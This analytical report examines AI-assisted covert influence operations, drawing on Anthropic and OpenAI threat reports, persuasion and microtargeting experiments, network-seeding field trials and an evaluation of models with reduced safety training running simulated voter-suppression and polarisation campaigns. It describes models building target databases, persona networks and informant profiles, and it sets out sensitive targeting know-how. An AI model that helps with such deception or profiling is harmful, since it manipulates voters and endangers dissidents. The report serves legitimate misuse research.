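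The user had also built a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Claude helped write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and neither speech was to mention the UAE. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes ghost-written testimony delivered in a live council session, but in its account of this case it says it can't confirm that the testimony or the files reached their intended audiences.

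None of this work depended on an election, so OpenAI's ban on matching voters to campaign messages would not have covered the files on European lawmakers, but its rule against profiling individuals would have. The case also shows that operators target small groups of decision-makers, a possibility the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI accounts for.

### Campaign planning in Iran

The three Iranian accounts are the clearest example of campaign planning. Anthropic traced each to someone working in or for a state propaganda body: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which sends cultural attachés abroad; a propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad; and the Bina Cultural Observatory.

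The users had Claude draw up campaign plans, operating manuals, systems of personas, early warning procedures and schedules for amplifying posts. They also produced databases of targets, including international officials and Iranian opposition figures. One set of documents, under official branding, laid out a nine-part portfolio of international influence projects. Another covered organising the Supreme Leader's funeral, which is government event planning and not obviously an influence operation.

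Claude then helped turn the plans into propaganda. The users had it rework government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages and hoped to expand to 20. One user told Claude that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director", and some posts appeared to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens. Some attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND.

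If a company had refused only to write the posts, the operators would still have had a manual on how their personas should behave, which they could have given to human writers or another model.

### Operations that mainly needed text

In Kenya, one person came to Claude with topics, talking points and hashtags already chosen, and asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments from the public. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others said the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic concludes that the model mainly supplied "volume and the appearance of authenticity".

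The same person used the same template to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. This suggests that the person worked in marketing, had a convenient way to produce fake enthusiasm, and had little need for audience research.

The Bangladeshi operator wanted to reach rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, and chose this audience without any apparent help from Claude. He or she asked for simple stories "so even village people understand". A program then requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts, and Claude produced at least 1,500 headlines this way. The operator's choice of audience was crude and didn't need a model, so a ban on audience targeting would not have affected it.

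The French agency, LKM Company, published at least 8,913 articles on its fake local news sites. It often had Claude rewrite one real story with opposite political slants for different countries. Anthropic gives no indication that Claude chose which country got which slant. The agency seems to have changed sides depending on who was paying, so its clients may have made that choice.

The Russian state media workers added Claude to newsrooms that already had editors and audiences. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, for example, used it to turn local news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles.

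In the Central African Republic, the operator had Claude write for a radio station and help manage its staff. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It then helped score employees' articles and recommended whom to keep and whom to dismiss. Staffing is part of campaign planning, but a ban on voter targeting or influencer ranking would not cover it. Anthropic took the reused templates as a sign that people had done most of the other planning before they used Claude.

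### Deciding when to like a post

An earlier operation used Claude to make many small decisions. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial operator had connected the model to more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona that had its own political leanings. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, based on the interests of the operator's clients. It also wrote the comments.

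This is analytic help under most reasonable definitions, since the model chose whom to approach and how. But unlike a ranked list of influencers, its output was thousands of separate choices, most of them trivial, with no document for a reviewer to inspect. A function-based rule for this operation would have to cover decisions as small as whether to like a post.

The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. No post went viral, though the operator seems to have preferred long-term engagement to sudden popularity. Anthropic called the use of a model to direct the accounts especially novel at the time. It is a better example of automation than of clever analysis, because a person following simple instructions could have made the same choices more slowly.

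### Analysis in OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's reports contain many more small analytic requests, usually from operators who spent most of their time generating comments. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) described how Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, first asked ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about politics and suggest themes for replies. The company then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, typically ten words or fewer, praising President Marcos or criticising his vice-president. Finally, it had ChatGPT prepare statistics and sales pitches about the campaign.

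A Chinese operation in the same report came closer to network mapping. Its members wrote posts on both sides of the US tariff debate, some while posing as military veterans. They asked ChatGPT when to post to get the most engagement. They also asked for code to collect user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for advice on working out people's characteristics and affiliations from their profiles. Follower lists can be used to map a network, but OpenAI doesn't say that the operators did this.

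The group may have asked about posting times because Meta had caught it in 2022 and noticed that it posted during Chinese working hours, when most Americans were asleep. It could have found better times in any guide to social media marketing.

Russian operators working on the 2025 German election asked an AI model for public information about opposition activists and bloggers, including how to contact them. A group posing as consultants, which OpenAI thought was probably Chinese, described using machine learning to find influential voices online. That would be influencer ranking, but the description resembled marketing material, and OpenAI found only nine X accounts and one website linked to the group.

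OpenAI's October 2025 update of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a network, probably from China, that asked ChatGPT to identify niche blogs and loosely regulated forums in Europe, America and South-East Asia. The network also asked how to gain social media followers, including how to start a TikTok challenge. OpenAI compared the forum research to using a search engine and judged that ChatGPT had made it more convenient for the operators, but had not necessarily given them a new capability.

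The most ambitious planning in OpenAI's reports came from users linked to Rybar, a large pro-Russian media network. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that one user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The plan included recruiting local agents and holding large events. The user also asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon and sketched a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame protests. The most expensive project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

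The proposals were sales documents, and OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched them. It seems ChatGPT was used largely for editing and translation, with some research. Whoever wrote the proposals already had a fairly detailed idea of what to sell.

The cases that followed in 2026 look similar. In June, OpenAI described workers at a Chinese technology company who used ChatGPT to write and polish reports on their Facebook operations. The reports discussed groups, hashtags, advertising and recommendation systems, and proposed testing different topics on different audiences. It is unclear how much of that analysis came from ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI exposed the operators behind the supposed International Burke Institute. They mainly asked for posts to promote the institute's website, but they also repeatedly asked for summaries of posts from a dozen Telegram channels.

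### Reports to superiors

Several operators used ChatGPT for office work that is neither content help nor analytic help. One Chinese network had it draft a performance review, which OpenAI found closely matched the network's online activity. In another operation, about an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out someone else's instructions. According to OpenAI, these required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the user to report progress daily.

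By October 2026, writing internal reports could be an operation's main use of a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. The Russian users mostly asked ChatGPT to write reports for unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In most instances, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

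People did much of the substantive work. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians set up a supposed research centre and hired staff in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was original research by those employees.

An operator writing a report to a superior can use a model for analysis, for example by asking which posts did best and what to try next. If the operator only asks for better grammar, the model makes no decisions about the campaign. Bans on propaganda or voter targeting would not apply. Anthropic's rule against contributing to deceptive campaigns arguably would, if a progress report counts as part of the campaign's systems.

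Refusing to help operators write reports to their bosses might hinder a campaign very little, since it can go ahead with a badly written report. The reports are useful to OpenAI's investigators, but the people writing them have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### The overlap with surveillance

The strongest examples of models sorting and selecting people come from cases Anthropic classifies as surveillance. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts, then chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. An operator trying to influence the opposition rather than monitor it could start with the same list.

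Another user was building a commercial platform that Anthropic linked to S2T, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. The platform sorted people into six groups, including clerical, military and urban, and produced briefings that recommended counter-narratives. The user was also preparing more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic closed the user's account during the pilot stage and found no evidence that later stages had been used on real targets.

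A Chinese operation used Claude to help find and contact people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. Its operator, who spoke no Arabic, had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude helped turn these into profiles of potential informants, noting money problems, separation from family and disillusionment. Claude also scored them on how approachable they seemed, drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

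In this case, unlike in the nine influence operations, Anthropic found that Claude had helped map networks. The purpose was recruitment rather than public persuasion, but a targeted influence operation would need the same steps. Looking only at cases with "influence" in the title therefore underestimates how far people have used models for this kind of analysis.

OpenAI's models gave less help in two comparable cases. Users with apparent links to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT who funded a critical X account and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI said ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the answers.

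### Whether Claude replaced an office

Anthropic's strongest claim is that the work on manuals, dossiers, target databases and staff scoring systems "would otherwise need a staffed program office". If that is right, the case for restricting analytic help is much stronger.

The Emirati case fits the claim quite well, because one user ran five connected lines of work at once, from the fake accounts to the files on lawmakers. The operation in Syria fits too, because without an AI model the operator would have needed an Arabic speaker who understood the local dialect.

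Anthropic makes the same claim about the Iranian case, but that case is weaker evidence for it. These users belonged to or worked for state institutions that had employees, a doctrine and, in Mashhad, a content factory with dozens of activists. Without Claude, an institution might have had its staff write the manuals. It might also have reused an old manual or done without one, in which case Claude produced extra documents but didn't replace staff work. Nobody outside the institutions knows which would have happened, or whether anybody followed the manuals.

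The closest case to a before-and-after comparison also involves surveillance. Anthropic says that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Other factors may have contributed to this large change, and compiling files on believers in bulk is easier than changing people's minds at the same scale.

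OpenAI has generally been more cautious, writing in October 2025 that operators were repeatedly fitting AI into their existing workflows instead of designing new ones around it. Models improved considerably over the following year, which might explain why Anthropic's later cases look more impressive. But the Burke Institute operators were still using ChatGPT for isolated promotional posts in the summer of 2026, so better models don't automatically make operators more ambitious.

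Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a comparison group of similar operators who worked without its models, and they often can't see all the AI that an operation uses. OpenAI later worked out that the company behind the 100 fake accounts in Anthropic's 2025 case had previously used ChatGPT. A Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator.

In the Rybar case, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Both came from the same prompt, so the difference in views was probably due mostly to who posted them.

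This weakens the idea that better text makes a campaign succeed. It doesn't show that better analysis would, because OpenAI couldn't tell how the tweets reached those accounts, and the useful asset was an existing audience.

### Tests of autonomous campaigns

Anthropic has also tested whether a model can run an influence operation from start to finish. It introduced this test for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results in the model's system card (a developer's description of a model and its safety tests), explains how the test worked.

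The model had tools for using simulated social media platforms, which had moderation and users who could push back, so producing a lot of posts wasn't enough. In one scenario, the model had to fake a grassroots campaign to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it had to identify divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages suited to each group's culture. Each scenario had 70 criteria for success. Anthropic used versions of the models with reduced training against harmful behaviour, to measure what they could do if they didn't refuse.

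| Model, with reduced safety training | Voter suppression | Polarisation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% | 37.9% |

The percentages are the average share of criteria that a model met, so Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria for voter suppression and 29 of the 70 for polarisation.

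Anthropic reported that only Mythos Preview and the later Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. This presumably refers to an average across both scenarios, because Opus 4.6 also completed more than half of the voter suppression tasks. By that average, Mythos Preview only just passed half.

Although Mythos Preview passed half of the criteria, *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that it still needed substantial human direction for most steps. It could not manage personas and networks of accounts on its own, coordinate the delivery of posts, or deceive individuals at scale. External evaluators agreed. A programme office would do several of these tasks, so in April the model was far from replacing one without supervision.

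Like the case studies, the test doesn't include a comparison with a human team or an operator using an open-weight model, so it measures capability but not uplift. The scores are also out of date because Anthropic has since released stronger models, and a model that narrowly passed half in April is a poor guide to what they can do.

All three models did worse in the polarisation scenario, which depended more on analysing the audience. Mythos Preview scored about 17 percentage points lower in that scenario than in the voter suppression one. The scenarios differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that models find analysis harder than writing. But it fits the published cases, in which people usually chose the audience and the message themselves and used the model to produce the posts.

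## How much targeting and the choice of influencers add

A model could do more of the work of choosing audiences and messengers, but this matters only if better choices persuade more people or spread a message further. If they don't, a company gains little by refusing to help make them.

In experiments, tailoring an already effective message to each reader has usually added little to its effect. Matching finished ads to broad groups can add more. Who passes a message on also seems to matter, although in the clearest trial the researchers identified good messengers by asking neighbours.

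### Conversations with and without personal data

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

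Some of the models received information about the person they were talking to. In the simplest version, this was the person's starting score and a written explanation of it. In the others, the researchers added nine details, such as age, gender and party, and used them to train the model or to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Conversations that used no personal information moved opinions by 8.5 points on average. Using personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point. The gain is probably real, but only about a twentieth of the total effect.

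Other changes had larger effects. Models told to argue with facts and evidence were 2.29 points more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o with different later training differed by 3.50 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a second model choose the best replies from a small open-weight model, which raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine and made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so an operator would need access to that or a substitute, but wouldn't need to know anything about the audience.

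The extra facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Election experiments also suggest that much of chatbots' persuasive effect comes from the facts they use. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and that chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points. The chatbots became far less persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts.

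A smaller experiment found a much larger effect, but it can't be attributed to personal data alone, because the comparison was between GPT-4 with the data and a person without it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people to debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a person without it.

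That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and what the opponent knew. GPT-4 without the details had 21.9% higher odds than the human baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the details, which raised the odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49).

The researchers originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.07 and a confidence interval from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, so the details may have added nothing or a great deal. The experiment is still decent evidence that GPT-4 out-argued ordinary people when it had the details, but a usage policy on targeting depends on whether GPT-4 was more persuasive with them than without them.

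### Single messages

Earlier experiments mostly tested one message at a time. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages about digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO and renewable energy. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics. Others read one tailored to characteristics they didn't have, or one written with no personal data.

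Compared with a control group, the correctly tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 points, the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12 and the generic ones by 6.20. Across all issues, the gap between the correctly tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, but the generic messages were significantly more persuasive on China and NATO. Giving GPT-4 more characteristics to tailor to didn't reliably make its messages more persuasive.

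Messages tailored on a wrong guess did only about half as well as generic ones, so an operator with an old or inaccurate database might do better to ignore it.

Researchers who matched messages to personality have had more success. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's personalised messages had significantly more influence than generic ones, in studies with 1,788 participants in total. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found an advantage in four studies of political ads matched to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) showed that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage.

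The advantage may still be too small to matter much. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford plotted the results of one of these personality studies and found that the choice of ad made a far larger difference than personalising it. A campaign that sent everybody a good ad would beat one that personalised a bad ad.

Teeny and Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographics, when rich psychological traits work better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that campaigns have data on age, gender and party but rarely have personality scores. This is a good point about ordinary campaigns, but a model can now infer some personal traits from what people post. If personality matching works, profiling could supply the missing data and make analytic help more valuable than the demographic experiments suggest.

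*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailoring and conversation directly in two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers expressing political views in class. GPT-4 sent a generic message, sent a tailored one, argued with the participant over six turns, or interviewed the participant about possible reasons to change position. All four approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message.

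These experiments could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they could easily have missed a gain of 0.43 points. It is harder to explain why they found no clear advantage for conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a written message from it, and the difference was 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. The issues, instructions and participants' nationalities all differed between the studies, and any of these might explain the conflicting results.

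### Choosing among finished ads

The result most favourable to targeting comes from Ben Tappin and colleagues. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people first watched video ads about either an immigration bill or universal basic income. The researchers used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict which of these ads would work best for whom. More than 5,000 other people then saw a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the one the model predicted would work best for them.

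Choosing each person's ad by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Using more characteristics brought no further benefit. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

If targeting by party alone gives a campaign the whole benefit, it can send one ad to Democrats and another to Republicans without studying anyone in detail. Rules about individual profiles may not fully cover this. OpenAI's ban covers targeting by party. Anthropic's former ban would have stopped a campaign from looking up each voter's party, but arguably not from buying ads aimed at readers of a conservative magazine.

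The method also needs test results, which American campaigns often have. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. A covert operator could run similar surveys, but would have to pay for them before reaching any real voters. According to Tappin's co-author David Rand, even ordinary political advertisers struggle to get reliable information on attitudes and votes, whereas retailers soon learn whether somebody bought their product.

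### Why the results differ

Tappin's team knew how each group had reacted to each ad. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 no such data when they asked it to work out what would appeal to, for instance, a religious Republican in her sixties. They suspect that GPT-4 may have reduced groups to stereotypes, as if all Democrats thought alike. A model that is poor at guessing what people want to hear could still be useful for analysing test results.

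Personal data probably adds less to a conversation than to a leaflet. After a few turns, someone who dislikes a policy has usually said why, so even a model that started with no information about them can respond to their reasons. Whoever sends a leaflet has to guess those reasons in advance.

The comparison group also affects how effective targeting looks. A tailored message will usually persuade people more than no message, because most competent messages do. Hackenburg and Margetts would have had a striking result if they had compared their tailored messages only with the control group. Salvi's headline figure compares GPT-4 with human opponents, so it partly measures how well GPT-4 argues. Tappin's comparison was the most demanding because it was with the best ad available.

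Percentages can also make similar gains look very different. AIhub describes the 3.9-point shift among Trump voters as about four times the effect of traditional ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections, which would mean those ads moved voters by about one point. A 70% improvement on a one-point effect is 0.7 points, not far from the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. But issue ads may well have larger effects than election ads, so a 70% improvement on them would add more points.

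### One percentage point or twice the audience

A one-point shift on an opinion scale may come from many people moving slightly, so it doesn't mean that one person in a hundred changed sides. For simplicity, suppose instead that a campaign counts the people who end up agreeing with it, and that targeting raises the share it persuades by one percentage point. The table gives the number of changed opinions in two cases.

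| Campaign | If the plain message persuades 5% | If the plain message persuades 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message to 10,000 people | 500 | 100 |
| Targeted message to 10,000 people | 600 | 200 |
| Plain message to 20,000 people | 1,000 | 200 |

With the stronger message, targeting changes 100 more opinions and doubling the audience changes 500 more. With the weaker one, both change the same number. The value of targeting depends on how large its gain is relative to the original effect. Adding one point to a five-point effect changes as many opinions as enlarging the audience by 20%, while adding one point to a one-point effect changes as many as doubling it.

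By this measure, using personal data in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was equivalent to reaching about 5% more people, since 0.43 is about 5% of 8.5. Tappin's best result was equivalent to reaching up to 70% more. Doubling the audience would do more than either, but a 70% gain would be valuable if new readers are hard to find.

Reaching more people also costs money. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* that persuasion by chatbot costs an estimated $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods are currently easier to scale up. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily sit through a long political argument with a chatbot outside a survey.

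A small improvement in each message matters more when the audience is fixed. An operator who needs to persuade forty officials can't expand the audience, so improving each message may be the only way to persuade more of them.

These experiments also tested what to send people, but not whom to leave out. A campaign that can afford 10,000 leaflets might gain more by skipping its loyal supporters than by rewriting the text. In large online campaigns, the gain may be modest. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded from an experiment on digital advertising in a presidential election that even large campaigns probably have modest effects on which side's supporters turn out.

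### Choosing people to start with

Druckman points out in *Persuasive Political Targeting* that political targeting can match the message, the source or the setting to the audience. He found research on whether it works "relatively scarce and scattered". Influencer ranking and network mapping mostly concern the source, so experiments in which everyone hears from the same chatbot provide no evidence about these methods.

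The best evidence comes from field trials, mainly in villages. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2014), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues told three to five people in each of 213 Indian villages that anyone who rang a certain number could win a mobile phone and would at least get some cash. The researchers chose these people at random in a third of the villages, chose respected elders in another third, and in the rest chose people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news.

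The nominated people produced an average of 11.7 calls per village, the randomly chosen people 8.1, and the elders 6.9. Nomination therefore produced about 44% more calls than random choice, while choosing people by status did, if anything, slightly worse than random choice.

Nobody needed a map of the network to get this result. Banerjee and colleagues had already asked the same question in 33 villages whose networks they had mapped, and the people named there had high diffusion centrality. A person's diffusion centrality is the expected total number of times people hear a piece of news that starts with that person, if everyone who has heard it passes it to each contact with probability *q* in each of *T* rounds. For a network matrix **g**, it is the person's row total in *q***g** + (*q***g**)² + … + (*q***g**)^*T*.

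In the earlier example of gardeners and cyclists, let *q* be one half and *T* be two. Account A has three direct reposters, who each see its post with probability one half, so they contribute 1.5. A also has six two-step routes, each with probability one quarter, which add 1.5 for a total of 3. The same sum gives 2.25 for B and C, and 1.5 for D. D ranked first on betweenness but ranks fourth here because its posts reach only the two cyclists.

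Other trials also support nomination, though less dramatically. *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* describes a trial with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages. It compared targeting randomly chosen people, the people with the most connections, and friends of randomly chosen people. The last method works because people with many friends are more likely to be named as someone's friend. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), a review of such research, notes that targeting friends worked best for one of the two behaviours studied, and that this result depends on strong statistical assumptions.

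A larger Honduran trial had clearer results. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, studied 24,702 people in 176 villages during a 22-month health education programme. Using friends' nominations to choose households reduced the number of households needed to reach a given level of uptake across the village. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, so an operator who wants people to hear a rumour may get more from choosing good starting points than one who wants them to change how they vote.

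Hsiao and Christakis (2026) found that choosing the most connected people may also fail when those people are clustered together, as popular schoolchildren can be. Simulations in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) suggest that the best people to start with also depend on what is spreading. Scattering them across the network helps if one contact is often enough to convince someone. If people need to hear from several contacts, starting with a group of neighbours, who reinforce one another, can work better in a clustered network.

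None of this makes a large cascade predictable. The trials compare averages over many villages, and even the nominated people in India produced only about a dozen calls in communities of around a thousand people. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) argues that, without large field experiments, it is very hard to tell whether a way of choosing people works. An operator who runs one campaign from one ranked list will rarely find out whether the list helped.

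It is also unclear how far village results apply online. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that people could name the central members of a network of hundreds of thousands, so a computed ranking should be more useful in a network that large. They also chose news that didn't require much trust, unlike most political messages from unfamiliar accounts.

### Creators who already have an audience

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested messengers whom people did trust. During the 2024 American election, they recruited 4,716 adults aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for about five months. Some of these creators posted mainly about politics, while others posted mainly about subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally mentioned politics. A comparison group followed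 creators who almost never mentioned politics.

Participants who could earn $20 for passing quizzes watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Around election time, those who followed either political group held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than the comparison group's, partly because the comparison group became more conservative. These followers also directed about ten percentage points more of their donations to liberal causes, but there was no sign that they voted or protested more.

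The two kinds of creator had broadly similar effects, but the mostly apolitical ones made far fewer political videos, so each of those videos was probably more effective. Participants also rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. Chmel and colleagues consider the overall effects larger than those of typical campaign outreach.

This suggests that political commentators, the obvious influencers to rank highest, may be the wrong choice. An operator could use a model to read thousands of accounts and look for cooks and comedians with loyal followers who might be open to a cause. The researchers used an algorithm to match creators to each participant's interests, but they didn't compare it with random matching, so they can't say how much the algorithm contributed. An operator would still have to persuade or pay the creators on the list.

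### Covert campaigns, long exposure and other aims

Almost all the persuasion experiments involved volunteers who read or talked for a few minutes and then answered questions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalisation conflicting and notes that most studies used British and American samples and measured beliefs, not behaviour. Effects on beliefs can differ from effects on behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, the features that changed how persuasive an assistant was did not detectably change how much people relied on its advice.

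Little is known about what months of exposure to targeted messages would do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but that was the effect of a single conversation. If a small advantage from targeting accumulated over a hundred messages, a short experiment would miss it. The strongest models in that study also dated from May 2025 or earlier, and today's more capable models might tailor their arguments better.

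Participants in an experiment also know they are in one, whereas an influence operation depends on people not knowing who is talking to them. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, studied real campaigns with undisclosed sponsors. They used an app to record the ads thousands of Americans saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then checked official records to see which of them had voted.

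The researchers identified 59,771 ads that discouraged voting, which went disproportionately to non-white voters in battleground counties where minorities were the majority. After they adjusted for 35 other characteristics, turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen the ads and 67.75% among those who hadn't. Among the voters the sponsors had targeted most, the estimated gap was about 17 percentage points, though this estimate was much less precise.

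This study is a serious attempt to measure a covert campaign, but it is weak evidence of how much the ads achieved. Exposure to the ads was not randomized, and the difference in turnout was not statistically significant when Kim and colleagues compared exposed voters only with people who had seen other political ads, or only with people who had seen none. They also counted ads promoting third-party candidates as voter suppression. Their estimate of 4.7 million lost votes applies the 1.86-point gap to roughly the entire voting-age population, many of whom never saw the ads.

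The Russian Internet Research Agency targeted people using Facebook's ready-made interest categories, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history". Even if this targeting worked, it didn't require much analysis, and an AI company's refusal to help would not have prevented it.

Experiments on persuasion don't measure how much targeting helps with intimidation. An operator who wants to silence an exiled journalist doesn't need to change the journalist's opinion, and may need only a home address and the names of relatives. This kind of threat can't be made without personal data, whereas adding personal data makes a chatbot's argument about NATO about 5% more persuasive.

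## Where influence operations fail

Most of the influence operations that AI companies have caught reached few real people. The few that spread widely usually relied on someone who already had an audience, such as a radio station, a newspaper editor or a popular commentator. Distribution therefore seems to be the main constraint on operations that need a mass audience. The main constraint on operations aimed at a few officials, journalists or dissidents is less clear, because investigators mostly measure reach, and these operations don't need much of it.

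The limiting step in an influence operation is the one whose improvement would help the operation most. Nobody has properly tested which step that is. The closest thing to a test is the Rybar case, in which OpenAI found that when tweets were generated from a single prompt, the number of views each one got depended mostly on which account posted it.

### The Breakout ratings

Anthropic used the Breakout Scale to rate eight of the nine operations in its September 2026 report. OpenAI used it to rate 15 operations in its reports from June 2025 to October 2026. Italics mark the four operations in which analysis was a major part of Claude's work.

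| Category | Anthropic's cases | OpenAI's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Five | None | Russian research centre in Latin America |
| Four | Russian-run radio, Central African Republic | Invented Iranian journalists; alleged cult leader in Argentina; Russian articles in African news |
| Three | *Iranian institutions*; *Emirati operation*; fake news for Bangladesh | Rybar; Burke Institute; Chinese comments on TikTok and X |
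| Two | *Malaysian election platform*; *exiled Iranian opposition*; French agency | Six, including the Philippine marketing company |
| One | Fake grassroots posts, Kenya | Iranian tweets in English and Spanish; Chinese posts on technology and tariffs |

The operation in the Central African Republic got Anthropic's highest rating largely because it had its own FM station. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017, according to an investigation that Anthropic cites. The operator also got airtime on the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the material.

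The analysis-heavy operations got two Twos and two Threes. The Malaysian platform got only a Two, although it profiled voters in every constituency. The other four rated operations got a One, a Two, a Three and a Four, which gives the same median, so these low ratings don't show that analysis is of little help. If we leave out the radio station, the analysis-heavy operations did slightly better than the rest.

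Eight cases can't settle this either way. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and stopped several of the operations early. The French agency hadn't had time to build an audience, for example, and the Malaysian operator registered its fake news site only four months before the report came out.

The ratings are also fairly rough. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because its videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences. The Malaysian operation also used several platforms but got a Two.

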